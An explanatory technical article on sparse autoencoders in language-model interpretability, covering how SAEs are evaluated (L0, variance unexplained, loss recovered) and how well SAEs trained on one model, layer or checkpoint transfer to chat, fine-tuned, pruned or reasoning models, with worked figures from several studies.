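# Reusing trained sparse autoencoders across checkpoints, layers and fine-tuned models

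## What is a sparse autoencoder, and why reuse one?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that rewrites a language model's internal activations, the vectors it computes between input and output, as sums of a few directions from a large learned set. Researchers use SAEs in mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain a model's behaviour through its internal computations. Each SAE is normally trained on one layer of one version of one model. Someone who wants to study the next layer, or the same model after further training, can train a new SAE or reuse an existing one. Reusing one takes less compute, but an SAE trained on other activations may miss part of what the new activations contain.

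### The residual stream and its features

A transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps one running vector for each token. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, treated this vector, the residual stream, as the channel through which layers communicate. Each layer reads the stream, computes an update and adds it:

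$$x_{\ell+1} = x_\ell + \text{attention}_\ell + \text{MLP}_\ell$$

The attention part brings in information from other tokens, and the MLP part (a block of artificial neurons) works on each token separately. *Talking Heads*, a study of how layers pass information to one another, traces cases where an early layer writes a feature into a small subspace of the stream and a later layer reads it from there.

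Looking at one neuron at a time mostly fails to show what a vector like this contains. Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components* gives the example of a single neuron in a small model that is active on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a model represents more features than it has neurons or dimensions by assigning them overlapping directions. The overlap causes little interference as long as only a few features are present at once. On this view, interpreting the vector means finding these directions, which far outnumber its coordinates. Anthropic's *Towards monosemanticity* reports decomposing a layer of 512 neurons into more than 4,000 features.

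### The encoder, the decoder and the loss

An SAE searches for those directions without labels. It has two halves, which McDougall, Conmy and colleagues define in *Gemma Scope 2* (2025) as

$$f(x) = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f(x) + b_{\text{dec}}$$

Here $x$ is an activation vector with $n$ entries, and $f(x)$ is a much longer vector with $m$ entries, one per latent. Each latent has a row of $W_{\text{enc}}$, the direction used to detect it, and a column of $W_{\text{dec}}$, the direction it adds to the output. The encoder takes the dot product of $x$ with each row of $W_{\text{enc}}$, adds a bias, and applies the function $\sigma$. In early SAEs, $\sigma$ is a ReLU, which turns negative values into zero. The decoder then adds up the columns of $W_{\text{dec}}$ for the active latents, each multiplied by its latent's activation. The $m$ columns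 of $W_{\text{dec}}$ form the dictionary.

Training adjusts both halves to minimise

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert f(x) \rVert_1$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the sum of all latent activations, which penalises the SAE for using many latents, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of this penalty relative to the reconstruction error. Without the penalty, an SAE with more latents than input dimensions could copy its input with nearly all latents active, and we would learn nothing from the copy.

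The penalty uses the sum of activations as a stand-in for the number of active latents, which has no useful gradient. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues point out in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) that this penalty also shrinks every activation towards zero, including those that should be large. Two later designs separate the choice of active latents from the strength of their activations. TopK keeps the $K$ largest latents on each token and sets the rest to zero. JumpReLU gives each latent its own learned threshold, sets values below it to zero and leaves values above it unchanged.

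### L0, variance unexplained and loss recovered

The sparsity measure is L0, the average number of latents active per token. If 30 latents are active on one token, 40 on the next and 50 on a third, L0 over the three tokens is 40.

The fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) measures how much of the activations an SAE fails to reconstruct. It is the SAE's mean squared error divided by the error from predicting the average activation every time. If predicting the average gives an error of 50 and the SAE gives 10, the FVU is 0.2, and the SAE has explained 80% of the variance. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports an FVU of 0.226 at an L0 of 38.3 for a public SAE with about 16,000 latents on layer 6 of Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model. A related SAE with an L0 of 76.1 had an FVU of 0.186, so roughly doubling the number of active latents explained another four percentage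 points of the variance. An FVU figure is therefore hard to interpret without the L0.

Explained variance scores also depend on the denominator. *Llama Scope* (He, Shu and colleagues, 2024), a suite of SAEs for Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, divides by the squared length of the activation without first subtracting the average. If the average vector in the example above has a squared length of 150, the activations have a mean squared length of 200, and the same SAE with the same error of 10 has an explained variance of 95% instead of 80%. Scores from two suites can therefore be compared only after checking that both use the same formula.

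Loss recovered asks what the reconstruction error does to the language model. A researcher replaces the activation with the SAE's reconstruction in the middle of a forward pass, lets the remaining layers run, and measures the loss on next-token prediction. Ghilardi, Belotti and colleagues (2024), in *Accelerating Sparse Autoencoder Training via Layer-Wise Transfer Learning in Large Language Models*, use the standard formula:

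$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{L_{\text{zero}} - L_{\text{SAE}}}{L_{\text{zero}} - L_{\text{clean}}}$$

where $L_{\text{clean}}$ is the loss of the untouched model and $L_{\text{zero}}$ the loss after setting the activation to zero. With a clean loss of 2.0, a zeroed loss of 12.0 and a loss of 2.5 under the SAE, the score is 9.5/10, or 95%.

That score is less impressive than it sounds for the residual stream. Zeroing the output of one MLP removes one contribution among many, but zeroing the residual stream removes everything the model has computed about the token so far, including which token it was. This leaves the later layers with almost no information, and the resulting loss is so high that even a poor reconstruction recovers most of the gap. In the example, the SAE raised the loss by a quarter of its clean value, and it would have scored 75% against a milder baseline with a loss of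 4.0. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI report that their SAE with 16 million latents scores 98.2% by this measure on GPT-4, yet GPT-4 with the reconstruction spliced in predicts text only as well as a model trained with 10% of its pre-training compute. McDougall and colleagues and He, Shu and colleagues both report the plain increase in loss (0.5 in the example), which avoids the inflated baseline but leaves the reader to judge how bad an increase of that size is.

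A reused SAE has to be judged on all three measures together, because a poor fit can show up in any of them. L0 is fixed in a TopK SAE, but unfamiliar activations can still worsen its reconstruction. In an SAE that uses thresholds, L0 can change too. He, Shu and colleagues convert their TopK SAEs to thresholds after training. When they moved from the 1,024-token texts used in training to 8,192-token documents, L0 rose from 50 to 55, and the reconstruction error over the last 1,024 tokens was 12% higher. Good scores also do not guarantee useful latents. Gao and colleagues note that an infinitely wide SAE with a latent for each possible vector could reconstruct every activation perfectly with one active latent, and would explain nothing.

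### The burden of one SAE per layer and version

SAEs are small only in depth. Llama-3.1-8B has activations with 4,096 entries, and a common choice is a dictionary 32 times as wide, with 131,072 latents. The encoder and the decoder each hold 4,096 × 131,072 weights, so one SAE has

$$2 \times 4{,}096 \times 131{,}072 = 1{,}073{,}741{,}824$$

weights, about 1.07 billion, before biases. That is roughly an eighth of the language model it describes, for one site in one layer.

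For each of the 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B, He, Shu and colleagues trained SAEs on the residual stream, the attention output and the MLP output, plus a transcoder, a relative of the SAE that predicts an MLP's output from its input. They trained each of these at two widths, making 256 in total. The 128 wide ones have about 137 billion weights and the narrow ones another 34 billion, together more than twenty times as many as the model itself. All 256 describe one saved version of the model. Covering a chat version in the same detail would take another 256, and a study of ten training checkpoints would take 2,560. Few groups have the computing time or storage for that. In *Gemma Scope*, which describes a suite for Google's Gemma 2 models, Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) wrote that research with SAEs outside industry was limited by the high cost of training a full suite.

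Most researchers therefore work with the SAEs that a few groups have published, which cover base models more fully than chat models. A base model has only been pre-trained, while a chat model has been trained further to follow instructions and converse. Lieberum and colleagues worked mainly on base models and added chat SAEs only for the 9B size. Llama Scope covers only the base model. *Qwen-Scope* (2026), from Alibaba's Qwen team, has 544 residual-stream SAEs, one for every layer of seven models at each of two settings. Six of these are base models, and the seventh, Qwen3.5-27B, is a chat model.

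Gemma Scope 2, which Google DeepMind (2025) announced in December 2025, is the broadest of the current suites. It covers the Gemma 3 models at five sizes from 270 million to 27 billion parameters, each in a base and a chat version. McDougall and colleagues made the chat SAEs by taking the base SAEs and continuing to train them on responses that the chat models had generated to real users' prompts. They say this speeds up convergence and keeps base and chat SAEs directly comparable. The suite therefore has no chat SAEs trained from scratch against which to check the reused ones.

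SAEs trained directly on chat models are rarer. In *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe a set for the chat versions of Qwen3-1.7B, 4B and 8B. In June 2026 they said they would release the weights in the coming months. For the 8B model, the set covers only the first nine layers. For Qwen3-1.7B, the release would give researchers separately trained SAEs for the base and chat models, but the comparison would not be clean because the SAEs were trained differently. The base-model SAEs, from Qwen-Scope, use TopK and in-house pre-training text, while the chat-model SAEs use JumpReLU and a public collection of educational web pages. A latent found in only one of the two could come from the difference in model, activation function or training text.

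### Three things called reuse

The simplest method is frozen reuse, in which a researcher takes an SAE trained on one model, layer or checkpoint (the donor) and applies it to another (the target) without changing its weights. He, Shu and colleagues did this when they ran SAEs trained on the base model on the activations of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the chat version. This requires no further training. Each latent keeps its number, so researchers can look up any existing description of it, though that description may not be accurate on the target.

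A warm start initializes a new SAE with the donor's weights, then continues training on the target's activations, ideally for much less time than training from scratch would take. A native SAE, one trained on the target from scratch, starts with random decoder directions, and its encoder usually starts as the transpose of the decoder. Gemma Scope 2 used warm starts for its chat SAEs, and Ghilardi and colleagues used them between neighbouring layers of Pythia-160M, a small research model with 12 layers. A warm start produces a second SAE that must be stored separately, and its latents may no longer match the donor's.

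Reuse can also mean training a single SAE on activations pooled from a group of layers, with no donor SAE or later adaptation. This divides the number of SAEs by the size of the group, but it works only if each feature keeps roughly the same direction across those layers. A crosscoder relaxes that condition because it has one set of latents but a separate decoder for each layer.

### Why a donor might fit

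A sparse autoencoder trained on one layer may work on the next because each layer adds to the existing residual stream. After 16 layers, the stream is the sum of the token's initial vector and 32 updates, two from each layer, and the 17th layer adds two more. Unless those two are unusually large, most of the vector stays the same, and a direction that represents a feature in one layer will probably represent it in the next. Ghilardi and colleagues base their method on this kind of redundancy and cite earlier measurements of small angles between the activations of adjacent layers.

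Fine-tuning changes all the layers at once, but often only a little. Chopra (2026), in *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, trained copies of Gemma 3 1B on four narrow tasks and compared activations at three depths before and after fine-tuning. The cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way, never fell below 0.96. Judging by this similarity alone, a donor SAE should fit the fine-tuned model almost perfectly.

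But the agreement was much worse when Chopra passed the same activations through a frozen SAE with 262,000 latents and compared the latents instead. After training on a language-inference task, the similarity at layer 22 of 26 was 0.960 for the raw activations and 0.557 for the latents. At layer 7, the figures were 0.996 and 0.874. The study is a preprint by a single researcher. Its "base" model is the chat version of Gemma 3 1B, which Chopra fine-tuned further on at most 2,000 examples per task. The study therefore does not measure the step from a base model to its chat version, which involves far more training.

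Two facts make the gap between the two numbers less surprising. If two vectors have equal length and a cosine of 0.96, their difference is 28% as long as either vector, which is enough to push some latents across their thresholds. A high cosine can also come from a component that all activations share. In the FVU example above, where the average vector accounted for 150 of a mean squared length of 200, two activations with nothing in common except that average would have a cosine of about 0.75.

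## Does an SAE trained on a base model work on its chat version?

An SAE trained on a base model works on the chat version of most models that researchers have tried, with some loss of accuracy. The chat model predicts text almost as well with the base SAE's reconstruction as with that of an SAE trained on the chat model itself. The base SAE explains less of the variance in the chat model's activations, by five to ten percentage points in most tests. It failed completely on one model, the first version of Gemma 2B.

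### Base and chat SAEs on Mistral-7B

An early test, published in July 2024, covered three pairs of base and chat models: Mistral-7B, Qwen1.5 0.5B and the first-generation Gemma 2B. For each pair, the researchers trained one SAE on the base model and one on the chat model, then ran both SAEs on both models. Both were trained on the same middle layer of the residual stream and on the same text from the Pile, a large public collection of web pages, books and code. Each model's own SAE served as a baseline for the reused one, which would otherwise be hard to judge because some models' activations are harder to reconstruct than others.

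The Mistral-7B SAEs had about 131,000 latents and were trained on 800 million tokens of activations from layer 16 of 32. The scores were computed on 50,000 to 100,000 tokens of the Pile, excluding tokens whose activations had unusually large norms (fewer than 1%).

| SAE trained on | Run on | L0 | Loss recovered | Increase in loss | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | Base | 95 | 98.71% | 0.12 | 68.1% |
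| Chat | Base | 72 | 96.82% | 0.28 | 52.6% |
| Chat | Chat | 101 | 99.01% | 0.08 | 69.2% |
| Base | Chat | 126 | 98.85% | 0.10 | 60.9% |

In the last two rows, both SAEs run on the chat model, and by loss recovered they are almost equal. The chat model's loss was 1.70 with its activations untouched, 1.80 with the base SAE's reconstruction and 10.37 with the activation set to zero. The base SAE's score is therefore

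$$\frac{10.37 - 1.80}{10.37 - 1.70} = \frac{8.57}{8.67} \approx 98.85\%$$

Dividing by 8.67 makes the differences between SAEs look small. The native SAE's reconstruction gave a loss of 1.78, and the two SAEs' losses differ by 0.02, which is about 0.2% of 8.67.

The base SAE looks worse when measured by explained variance. It leaves 39.1% of the variance unexplained, against 30.8% for the native SAE, so its error is about 27% larger. It also has more active latents per token, 126 against 101, which normally improves reconstruction, so the gap would probably be wider at equal L0.

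Transfer from the chat model to the base model was worse. On the base model, the chat SAE explained 52.6% of the variance, compared with 68.1% for the base SAE, and increased the loss by more than twice as much. When only chat SAEs are available, as for Qwen3.5-27B in Qwen-Scope, they may fit the base version less well than a base SAE would fit the chat version.

On Qwen1.5 0.5B, the base SAE explained less of the chat model's variance than the native SAE did (59.2% against 76.1%, or 71% more unexplained variance), but it raised the loss less (0.24 against 0.43). This can happen because next-token prediction depends heavily on some directions in the residual stream and very little on others. SAE training penalizes reconstruction error equally in all directions, so a lower total error does not guarantee a smaller error in the directions that affect the output.

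The researchers also tested the SAEs on the chat models' responses to about 50 instructions from Alpaca, a public instruction dataset. On Mistral-7B's responses, the base SAE explained 49.7% of the variance and raised the loss by 0.33, while the native SAE explained 54.4% and raised it by 0.30. The gap in explained variance is smaller than on the Pile, but only because the native SAE lost more accuracy than the base SAE did. The native SAE had also trained only on the Pile, so the responses were unfamiliar text for both. On Qwen's responses, the base SAE explained 57.0% of the variance and the native SAE 66.6%. The base SAE no longer had the advantage on loss, which it raised by 0.69, compared with 0.58 for the native SAE. Because the sample is small, these figures are best read as a rough check on the Pile results.

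### Chat text and chat weights

The main comparison on the Pile changed the model's weights but kept the text the same. In practice the text changes too, because a chat model reads conversations and the base SAE was trained on web pages. In *Feature Drift*, Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) measured the two changes separately. They trained base SAEs for six models (Gemma 2 at 2B and 9B, Llama-3.2-3B, Llama-3.1-8B, and Qwen2.5 at 3B and 7B) at about 35%, 55% and 75% of each model's depth. Each is a TopK SAE with 65,536 latents, 100 of which are active on any given token.

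They ran each base SAE in three settings: the base model on SlimPajama, the pre-training text on which the SAE had trained; the base model on LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of real conversations with chatbots; and the chat model on those same conversations. Switching from SlimPajama to conversations raised the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) by about 5 percentage points, and switching to the chat model added another 2 to 3.

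So well over half of the damage already occurs when the base model reads conversations, before any fine-tuning. This suggests that including conversations in the base SAE's training text could reduce the damage without a separate SAE for each chat model.

Galichin and colleagues also trained native SAEs on the chat models' activations for conversations. These explained about 9 points more of the variance than the reused base SAEs did. Limited computing resources restricted the native SAEs to 0.5 billion training tokens, against 2 billion for the base SAEs. More training usually lowers the error, so the gap would probably have been wider with equal budgets. The gap does not isolate the effect of the chat models' changed weights, however, because only the native SAEs had trained on conversations.

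On Mistral-7B, changing the weights alone had caused a larger drop. On the same text, the base SAE explained 68.1% of the variance on its own model but 60.9% on the chat model, a drop of 7.2 points. The two tests used different models, kinds of SAE and text, and raw web pages are less like a chat model's fine-tuning data than conversations are. The estimate of 2 to 3 points therefore cannot be assumed to hold for every chat model.

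Qwen2.5 was an exception among the six models, as its SAEs lost very little accuracy in any setting. Galichin and colleagues attribute this to Qwen's base models, which they say were already trained on a substantial amount of conversation. That would explain why replacing the base model with the chat model had little effect. It explains less well why changing the text also had little effect, since the Qwen SAEs themselves were trained only on SlimPajama.

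From these results, they argue that fine-tuning mostly changes when existing features activate, and they support this with measurements of that change and an experiment on refusals. A base SAE's reconstruction error on a chat model is moderate and fairly similar across several model families, at least up to three-quarters of the way through the network.

### Tests with the published suites

Two of the groups that published large SAE suites tested transfer. Lieberum and colleagues trained SAEs directly on the chat version of Gemma 2 9B, at layers 9, 20 and 31 of 42. These SAEs had the same number of training tokens as base SAEs of the same width, which removes the training imbalance that complicates the comparison by Galichin and colleagues. The training text was ordinary pre-training documents wrapped in the markers that open a user's turn and a model's turn. The evaluation used 1,024 responses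 that the chat model generated to prompts from the fine-tuning data of Gemini 1.0 Ultra, another Google model.

On these responses, the base SAEs raised the loss only slightly more than the native ones did, but the gap in FVU was larger. Lieberum and colleagues speculated that fine-tuning mostly changes how strongly the model uses old features and also adds some new, chat-specific ones. If the new features have little influence on the next token, an SAE that misses them will have a higher FVU but almost the same loss. The two curves alone cannot confirm this explanation.

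The same pattern could also arise because the loss is an average over all tokens, which hides large errors on a few important ones. Suppose a model decides whether to refuse a request at a single token in a 200-token response. If a reconstruction raises the loss on that token by 4 and doesn't change it on the others, the average rises by only 0.02, the same as the difference between the two SAEs on Mistral-7B. An SAE can therefore miss the features a researcher wants to study and still raise the loss only slightly, if few tokens need those features.

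He, Shu and colleagues tested more layers but had no SAEs trained on the chat model for comparison. They ran 4,000 chat histories from WildChat, another collection of real conversations, through Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and applied the base model's residual-stream SAEs, in two widths, at all 32 layers. Except at the last layer, they found no significant increase in L0 or in the loss added by the SAE. At layer 15, the wider SAE raised the loss by 0.162 in the base model and by 0.090 in the chat model.

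He, Shu and colleagues warn that the chat model's task may simply be less sensitive to errors in the activations, so their result does not show that the SAE suits the chat model better than the model it was trained on. They also did not report explained variance, the measure that worsened most when SAEs were reused in the other studies.

*Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models* (2024) used base-model SAEs on the chat version of Gemma 2 2B because *Gemma Scope* has none for that version. The experiments used the chat version because the base model did worse on a set of multiple-choice biology questions. In a short check on 409,000 tokens of OpenWebText, a collection of web pages, a base SAE raised the loss by 0.8631 in the base model and by 0.8860 in the chat model, which is less than 3% more. But both increases are several times larger than any in the Mistral-7B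 table, so this SAE loses a lot of useful information even on the base model. The check shows that transfer adds little to that error, but it doesn't show that the SAE fits the chat model well.

### The last layer

He, Shu and colleagues found that transfer got worse at the last layer of Llama-3.1-8B for both SAE widths, but they did not investigate why. A similar exception appears in a very different kind of model.

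Most language models write one token after another from left to right. A diffusion language model starts from a text in which some or all tokens are masked and fills them in over several steps. In *DLM-Scope*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs with identical settings on the base and instruction-tuned versions of one such model, Dream-7B, and compared the two sets at six layers of the tuned model. The base SAEs gave nearly the same results as the tuned model's own SAEs at layers 1, 5, 10, 14 and 23. At layer 27, the deepest, the base SAE raised the loss more than the tuned model's own SAE did, and the difference was large when the tuned model generated its own 30-token responses to instructions.

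The agreement at the other five layers is good evidence about loss but weaker evidence about reconstruction, because Wang and colleagues use Llama Scope's formula for explained variance, which raises the scores and shrinks the gaps between SAEs. With the numbers from the earlier example, a gap of 8 percentage points under the usual formula would shrink to 2. Two SAEs can therefore score almost the same under Llama Scope's formula and still differ by about as much as the Mistral-7B pair did.

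The failures at the end of the network may occur because the last layer's output goes almost directly into token prediction. Fine-tuning changes which tokens the model should produce, and no later layers remain to make that change. Wang and colleagues similarly suggest that the base model's deepest layer lacks directions that the tuned model needs to follow instructions. Chopra's fine-tunes of Gemma 3 1B also showed larger changes towards the end of the network.

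It is less clear at which layer the problem starts. Llama's SAEs transferred at every layer except the last, though this was judged only by loss and L0. In Dream-7B, the problem could start anywhere after layer 23. The native comparisons on Mistral-7B, Gemma 2 9B and the six models of Galichin and colleagues cannot show where it starts, because none covers layers beyond about three-quarters of the model's depth.

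### Pruned models

Developers also prune models, setting some of the weights to zero, so that they need less compute to run. In *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models*, Gupte, Chhabra and Khalili (2025) asked whether an SAE for the original model still works after pruning. They used WANDA to remove half of the weights in the attention and MLP matrices of GPT-2 Small and Gemma 2 2B. WANDA scores each weight by multiplying its size by the typical size of its input, then removes the lowest-scoring weights without retraining the model.

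They compared the original SAEs with new ones trained on the pruned models. For the residual stream at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, the original SAE explained 86.7% of the variance and the new one 88.3%. The pruned model had a loss of 3.125, which rose to 3.234 with the original SAE and to 3.297 with the new one. As with Qwen1.5, the SAE trained on the model itself reconstructed more of the activation but damaged the predictions more. For the attention output, the original SAE explained 80.2% of the variance and the new one 85.9%, with almost no difference in loss. The figures for the MLP output are doubtful because the loss without any SAE is 5.056 in the original SAE's column and 3.125 in the new one's. These two values should match if they describe the same model on the same text.

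Gupte and colleagues also tested how useful the latents are. One of their tests, RAVEL, measures whether editing latents can change one attribute of something, such as the country a city is in, without changing its other attributes. On the residual stream, neither SAE was clearly better, since the new one did better on all three attributes of cities and the original did better on all three attributes of Nobel laureates.

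Pruning is in one way an easier case than chat training, because it adds no new features for the original model's SAE to miss. The SAE still has to handle distorted versions of the features it already covers. Another common compression method is quantisation, which stores weights at lower precision. The study did not test it, so it is unclear whether the results extend to quantised models.

### Tokens with outlier norms

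The scores for Mistral-7B and Qwen1.5 exclude a small group of tokens on which the reused SAEs failed badly. These tokens have activation vectors that are far longer than usual. For Mistral-7B, the researchers scaled the activations to an average length of 64 and treated any longer than 200 as outliers. That cutoff removed 0.19% of the tokens in the base model and 0.22% in the chat model.

Most of the outliers occurred in predictable places. In Mistral-7B's chat version, 53% were beginning-of-sequence tokens, which are markers placed before the text, and 46% were newlines. In Qwen's chat version, all were within the first ten positions. In both versions of Gemma 2B, every outlier was a beginning-of-sequence token.

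When the researchers put these tokens back into the Mistral-7B test, the base SAE's mean squared error on the chat model rose about 546-fold, from 1,327 to 724,350. The native SAE's error stayed at 1,054. The base SAE's average L0 rose from 126 to 170. Only about one token in 450 was an outlier, so a rise of 44 in the average implies that roughly 20,000 latents were active on each outlier token.

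The length of the vectors explains part of this. Before the threshold is applied, a latent's response grows in proportion to the length of the activation. If an activation is ten times as long as usual and points in a slightly unfamiliar direction, the mismatch is also ten times as large and can push many latents over their thresholds. The squared error grows a hundredfold even if the error stays the same relative to the vector's length. A native SAE avoids the problem because these vectors appear many times in its training data and differ little from one text to the next, so it can learn to reconstruct them.

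Despite the failure on Mistral-7B, loss recovered fell only from 98.85% to 98.38%. Explained variance fell from 60.9% to 32.2%, which is still a surprisingly small drop for an error 546 times as large. The score was probably an average of separate ratios for each token, which limits the influence of a few enormous errors. Pooling the squared errors over all tokens before dividing would have given an explained variance far below zero.

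On Qwen1.5, including the outliers reversed which SAE raised the loss more. Without them, the base SAE raised the loss by 0.24 and the native SAE by 0.43. Including them increased the base SAE's figure to 0.70 and left the native SAE's at 0.43. A bad reconstruction at the start of a text also worsens predictions at later positions, because every later token can attend to it in later layers.

Later studies have mostly avoided these tokens. Galichin and colleagues left out beginning-of-sequence and end-of-sequence tokens when they collected activations. Lieberum and colleagues trained their chat SAEs on every position except the marker that opens the user's turn, where the norms are also much larger. A researcher who reuses an SAE can similarly keep the original activation wherever its norm is too high. Filtering by norm is safer than removing only special tokens, because nearly half of the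 outliers in Mistral-7B's chat version were ordinary newlines. In the 2024 test, briefly training the base SAE further on the chat model also largely repaired it.

### The failure on Gemma v1 2B

Leaving out the outliers did not help for the first-generation Gemma 2B. On the Pile, the chat model had a loss of 3.13 with its activations untouched and 3.19 with the native SAE's reconstruction. The loss rose to 10.12 with the base SAE's reconstruction and to 12.45 with the whole activation set to zero. The base SAE recovered only 25% of the loss added by zeroing the activation, a measure on which even mediocre SAEs tend to score above 95%.

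The base SAE's explained variance on the chat model was −1,499%, so its error was about 16 times as large as the error from predicting the average activation every time. Part of the problem was that too many latents were active. The number active per token (L0) was 39 on the base model and 219 on the chat model, and each wrongly active latent adds a direction to the reconstruction that the activation does not contain.

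The reverse transfer was even worse. The chat SAE activated an average of 6,928 of its 32,768 latents when run on the base model, and it raised the loss to 98.30. Setting the activation to zero would have given a far lower loss.

The researchers attributed the failure to the models' weights, which differ more between the base and chat versions of Gemma v1 2B than they usually do between a base model and its fine-tuned version. This explanation is reasonable, but it does not identify which of the changes made the SAE fail. In tests by Lieberum and colleagues and by Galichin and colleagues, base SAEs for the next generation, Gemma 2, did work on the chat versions at 2B and 9B.

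### Predicting a failure in advance

If the distance between weights explains the failure on Gemma, it might also predict other failures. Another possible predictor is the cosine similarity between the two models' activations on the same text. *Do Sparse Autoencoders (SAEs) transfer across base and finetuned language models?*, a project written for an AI safety course, compared this similarity with how well base SAEs transferred to two specialised models. These were MetaMath, a version of Mistral-7B fine-tuned on mathematics problems, and a version of Gemma v1 2B fine-tuned to write Python code. The project ran SAEs published by others on 256,000 tokens of the text they were trained on.

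| Model | Cosine with base activations | L0 | Increase in loss | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | – | 83 | 0.15 | 68% |
| Mistral-7B, mathematics | 0.965 | 90 | 0.16 | 58% |
| Gemma v1 2B | – | 54 | 0.51 | 97% |
| Gemma v1 2B, Python | 0.669 | 85 | 4.21 | −1,027% |

The SAE transferred to the mathematics model about as well as another SAE had transferred to Mistral-7B's chat version. The loss barely changed, and explained variance fell by 10 points. The SAE failed on the Python model, but that result is weak evidence about training on code, because the Python model started from Gemma's chat version, and transfer from base to chat had already failed in the earlier test.

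The project also compared individual latents' activations in the base model with their activations in the fine-tuned model. In a sample that excluded latents that were almost always or almost never active, the average correlation was 0.958 for the mathematics model and 0.39 for the Python model. About 10% of the sampled latents in the Python model still had a correlation above 0.8, so some latents may keep working after the overall reconstruction has become useless. The project presents this as tentative because it did not examine what those latents respond to.

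The higher cosine went with the better transfer, but the comparison covers only two models, and *Do Sparse Autoencoders (SAEs) transfer across base and finetuned language models?* calls the link anecdotal. The link is geometrically plausible. For vectors of equal length, the difference between them grows from about 26% of their length at a cosine of 0.965 to about 81% at 0.669. An SAE trained on one set of vectors would have to be very robust to handle the larger difference.

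High similarity does not guarantee a good fit. The mathematics model lost 10 points of explained variance at a cosine of 0.965, and Chopra's experiments also showed that latents can change far more than such a cosine suggests. SAEs can also transfer when similarity is lower on some tokens. Galichin and colleagues compared base and chat activations on identical text in six models. The median share of tokens with a cosine below 0.9 across the six models was 13% to 17%, depending on depth, yet base SAEs transferred to those models with moderate losses. A very low average cosine is therefore a good reason to expect failure, but the measure seems too coarse to predict the size of an ordinary loss.

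Computing the cosine also saves little work, because it requires running both models on the same text and comparing their activations. Running the base SAE on the fine-tuned model takes about the same effort and measures the fit directly. Weight distance is more useful as a screen, because one can compute it without running either model and could quickly rank hundreds of fine-tuned versions. So far it has been used to explain one failure after the fact, and nobody in these studies proposed a distance above which an SAE should be rejected.

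A chat model whose own loss on pre-training text is much higher than the base model's may also be a poor fit for the base SAE. In the July 2024 test, the loss on the Pile was 0.19 higher in Mistral-7B's chat version than in its base version, 0.70 higher in Qwen1.5's and 1.02 higher in Gemma's. The models rank in the same order by how much less variance the base SAE explained on the chat model than the native SAE did. Three models are far too few to establish a rule, and the loss also rose considerably for Qwen, though only Gemma's SAE failed outright.

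### Models trained to reason

The models in these tests had been trained to converse, solve mathematics problems or write code, or had half of their weights pruned. None of the tests applied a base SAE to a model trained with reinforcement learning to reason at length before it answers. Galichin and colleagues cite some indirect evidence about such models from Ward and colleagues (2025), who found a direction in the activations of a base model, Llama-3.1-8B. Adding this direction to the activations of a version trained to reason makes that version backtrack (abandon a line of thought and try another). Adding it to the base model's own activations does not. The direction was therefore present before the reasoning training, which gave it a new effect.

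If other reasoning behaviours also build on directions that the base model already has, a base SAE could cover them. It may still miss them, because it learns the directions that are common in its training text, and long passages of trial and correction are rare on ordinary web pages. In the six models of Galichin and colleagues, changing the text reduced the SAE's performance more than changing the weights did. A test on a reasoning model would need to separate these two effects in the same way, by running the base SAE on reasoning text first in the base model and then in the model trained to produce that text.

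## How much extra training does a reused SAE need?

A few million tokens of further training brought base SAEs close to native ones on two chat models. On Mistral-7B's chat version, the reused SAE needed only 5 million tokens, compared with 800 million for the native SAE. This was a single experiment with an untuned recipe, and it measured reconstruction, sparsity and loss but not the meaning of individual latents. Other studies examine which text to use for the extra training and how to stop it from overwriting what the donor SAE already represents.

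### Fine-tuning a base SAE on chat activations

The July 2024 test started with the base SAE for Mistral-7B and continued training it on the chat model's activations on text from the Pile. It kept the original loss function and sparsity penalty weight. The learning rate, which sets the size of each weight update, rose linearly to its original value over the first 5% of the tokens and fell to zero over the last 20%.

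They made two changes. The first was a batch size of 256 activations instead of 4,096, which gives more updates per token:

$$\frac{5{,}000{,}000}{256} \approx 19{,}500 \qquad \frac{800{,}000{,}000}{4{,}096} \approx 195{,}000$$

The fine-tuned SAE therefore saw 160 times fewer tokens than the native one but had only 10 times fewer weight updates.

The second change was to apply the full sparsity penalty from the first step, whereas the original training had increased it gradually. A gradual increase lets randomly initialised latents learn useful directions before the penalty pushes their activations towards zero. It is less necessary for a trained SAE, whose latents already have useful directions.

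The researchers evaluated the result on the Pile and this time kept the tokens with outlier norms. They repeated the experiment on Qwen1.5 0.5B with 2.5 million tokens.

| Chat model | SAE | L0 | Increase in loss | Variance explained | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | Base, frozen | 170 | 0.14 | 32.2% | 724,350 |
| Mistral-7B | Base, fine-tuned | 86 | 0.11 | 65.4% | 1,189 |
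| Mistral-7B | Native | 101 | 0.08 | 69.4% | 1,054 |
| Qwen1.5 0.5B | Base, frozen | 46 | 0.70 | −160.2% | 67,934 |
| Qwen1.5 0.5B | Base, fine-tuned | 28 | 0.39 | 74.2% | 215 |
| Qwen1.5 0.5B | Native | 28 | 0.43 | 76.2% | 198 |

Most of the improvement on Mistral-7B came from the outliers. With outliers excluded, the frozen SAE explained 60.9% of the variance and the native SAE 69.2%. The fine-tuned SAE's low squared error shows that it now reconstructs the outliers well, so its score of 65.4% should be close to its score on ordinary tokens. On those tokens, fine-tuning closed a little over half of the gap to the native SAE. On Qwen, fine-tuning raised the score from 59.2% to 74.2%, which by the same calculation closed almost nine-tenths of the gap to the native SAE's score of about 76%.

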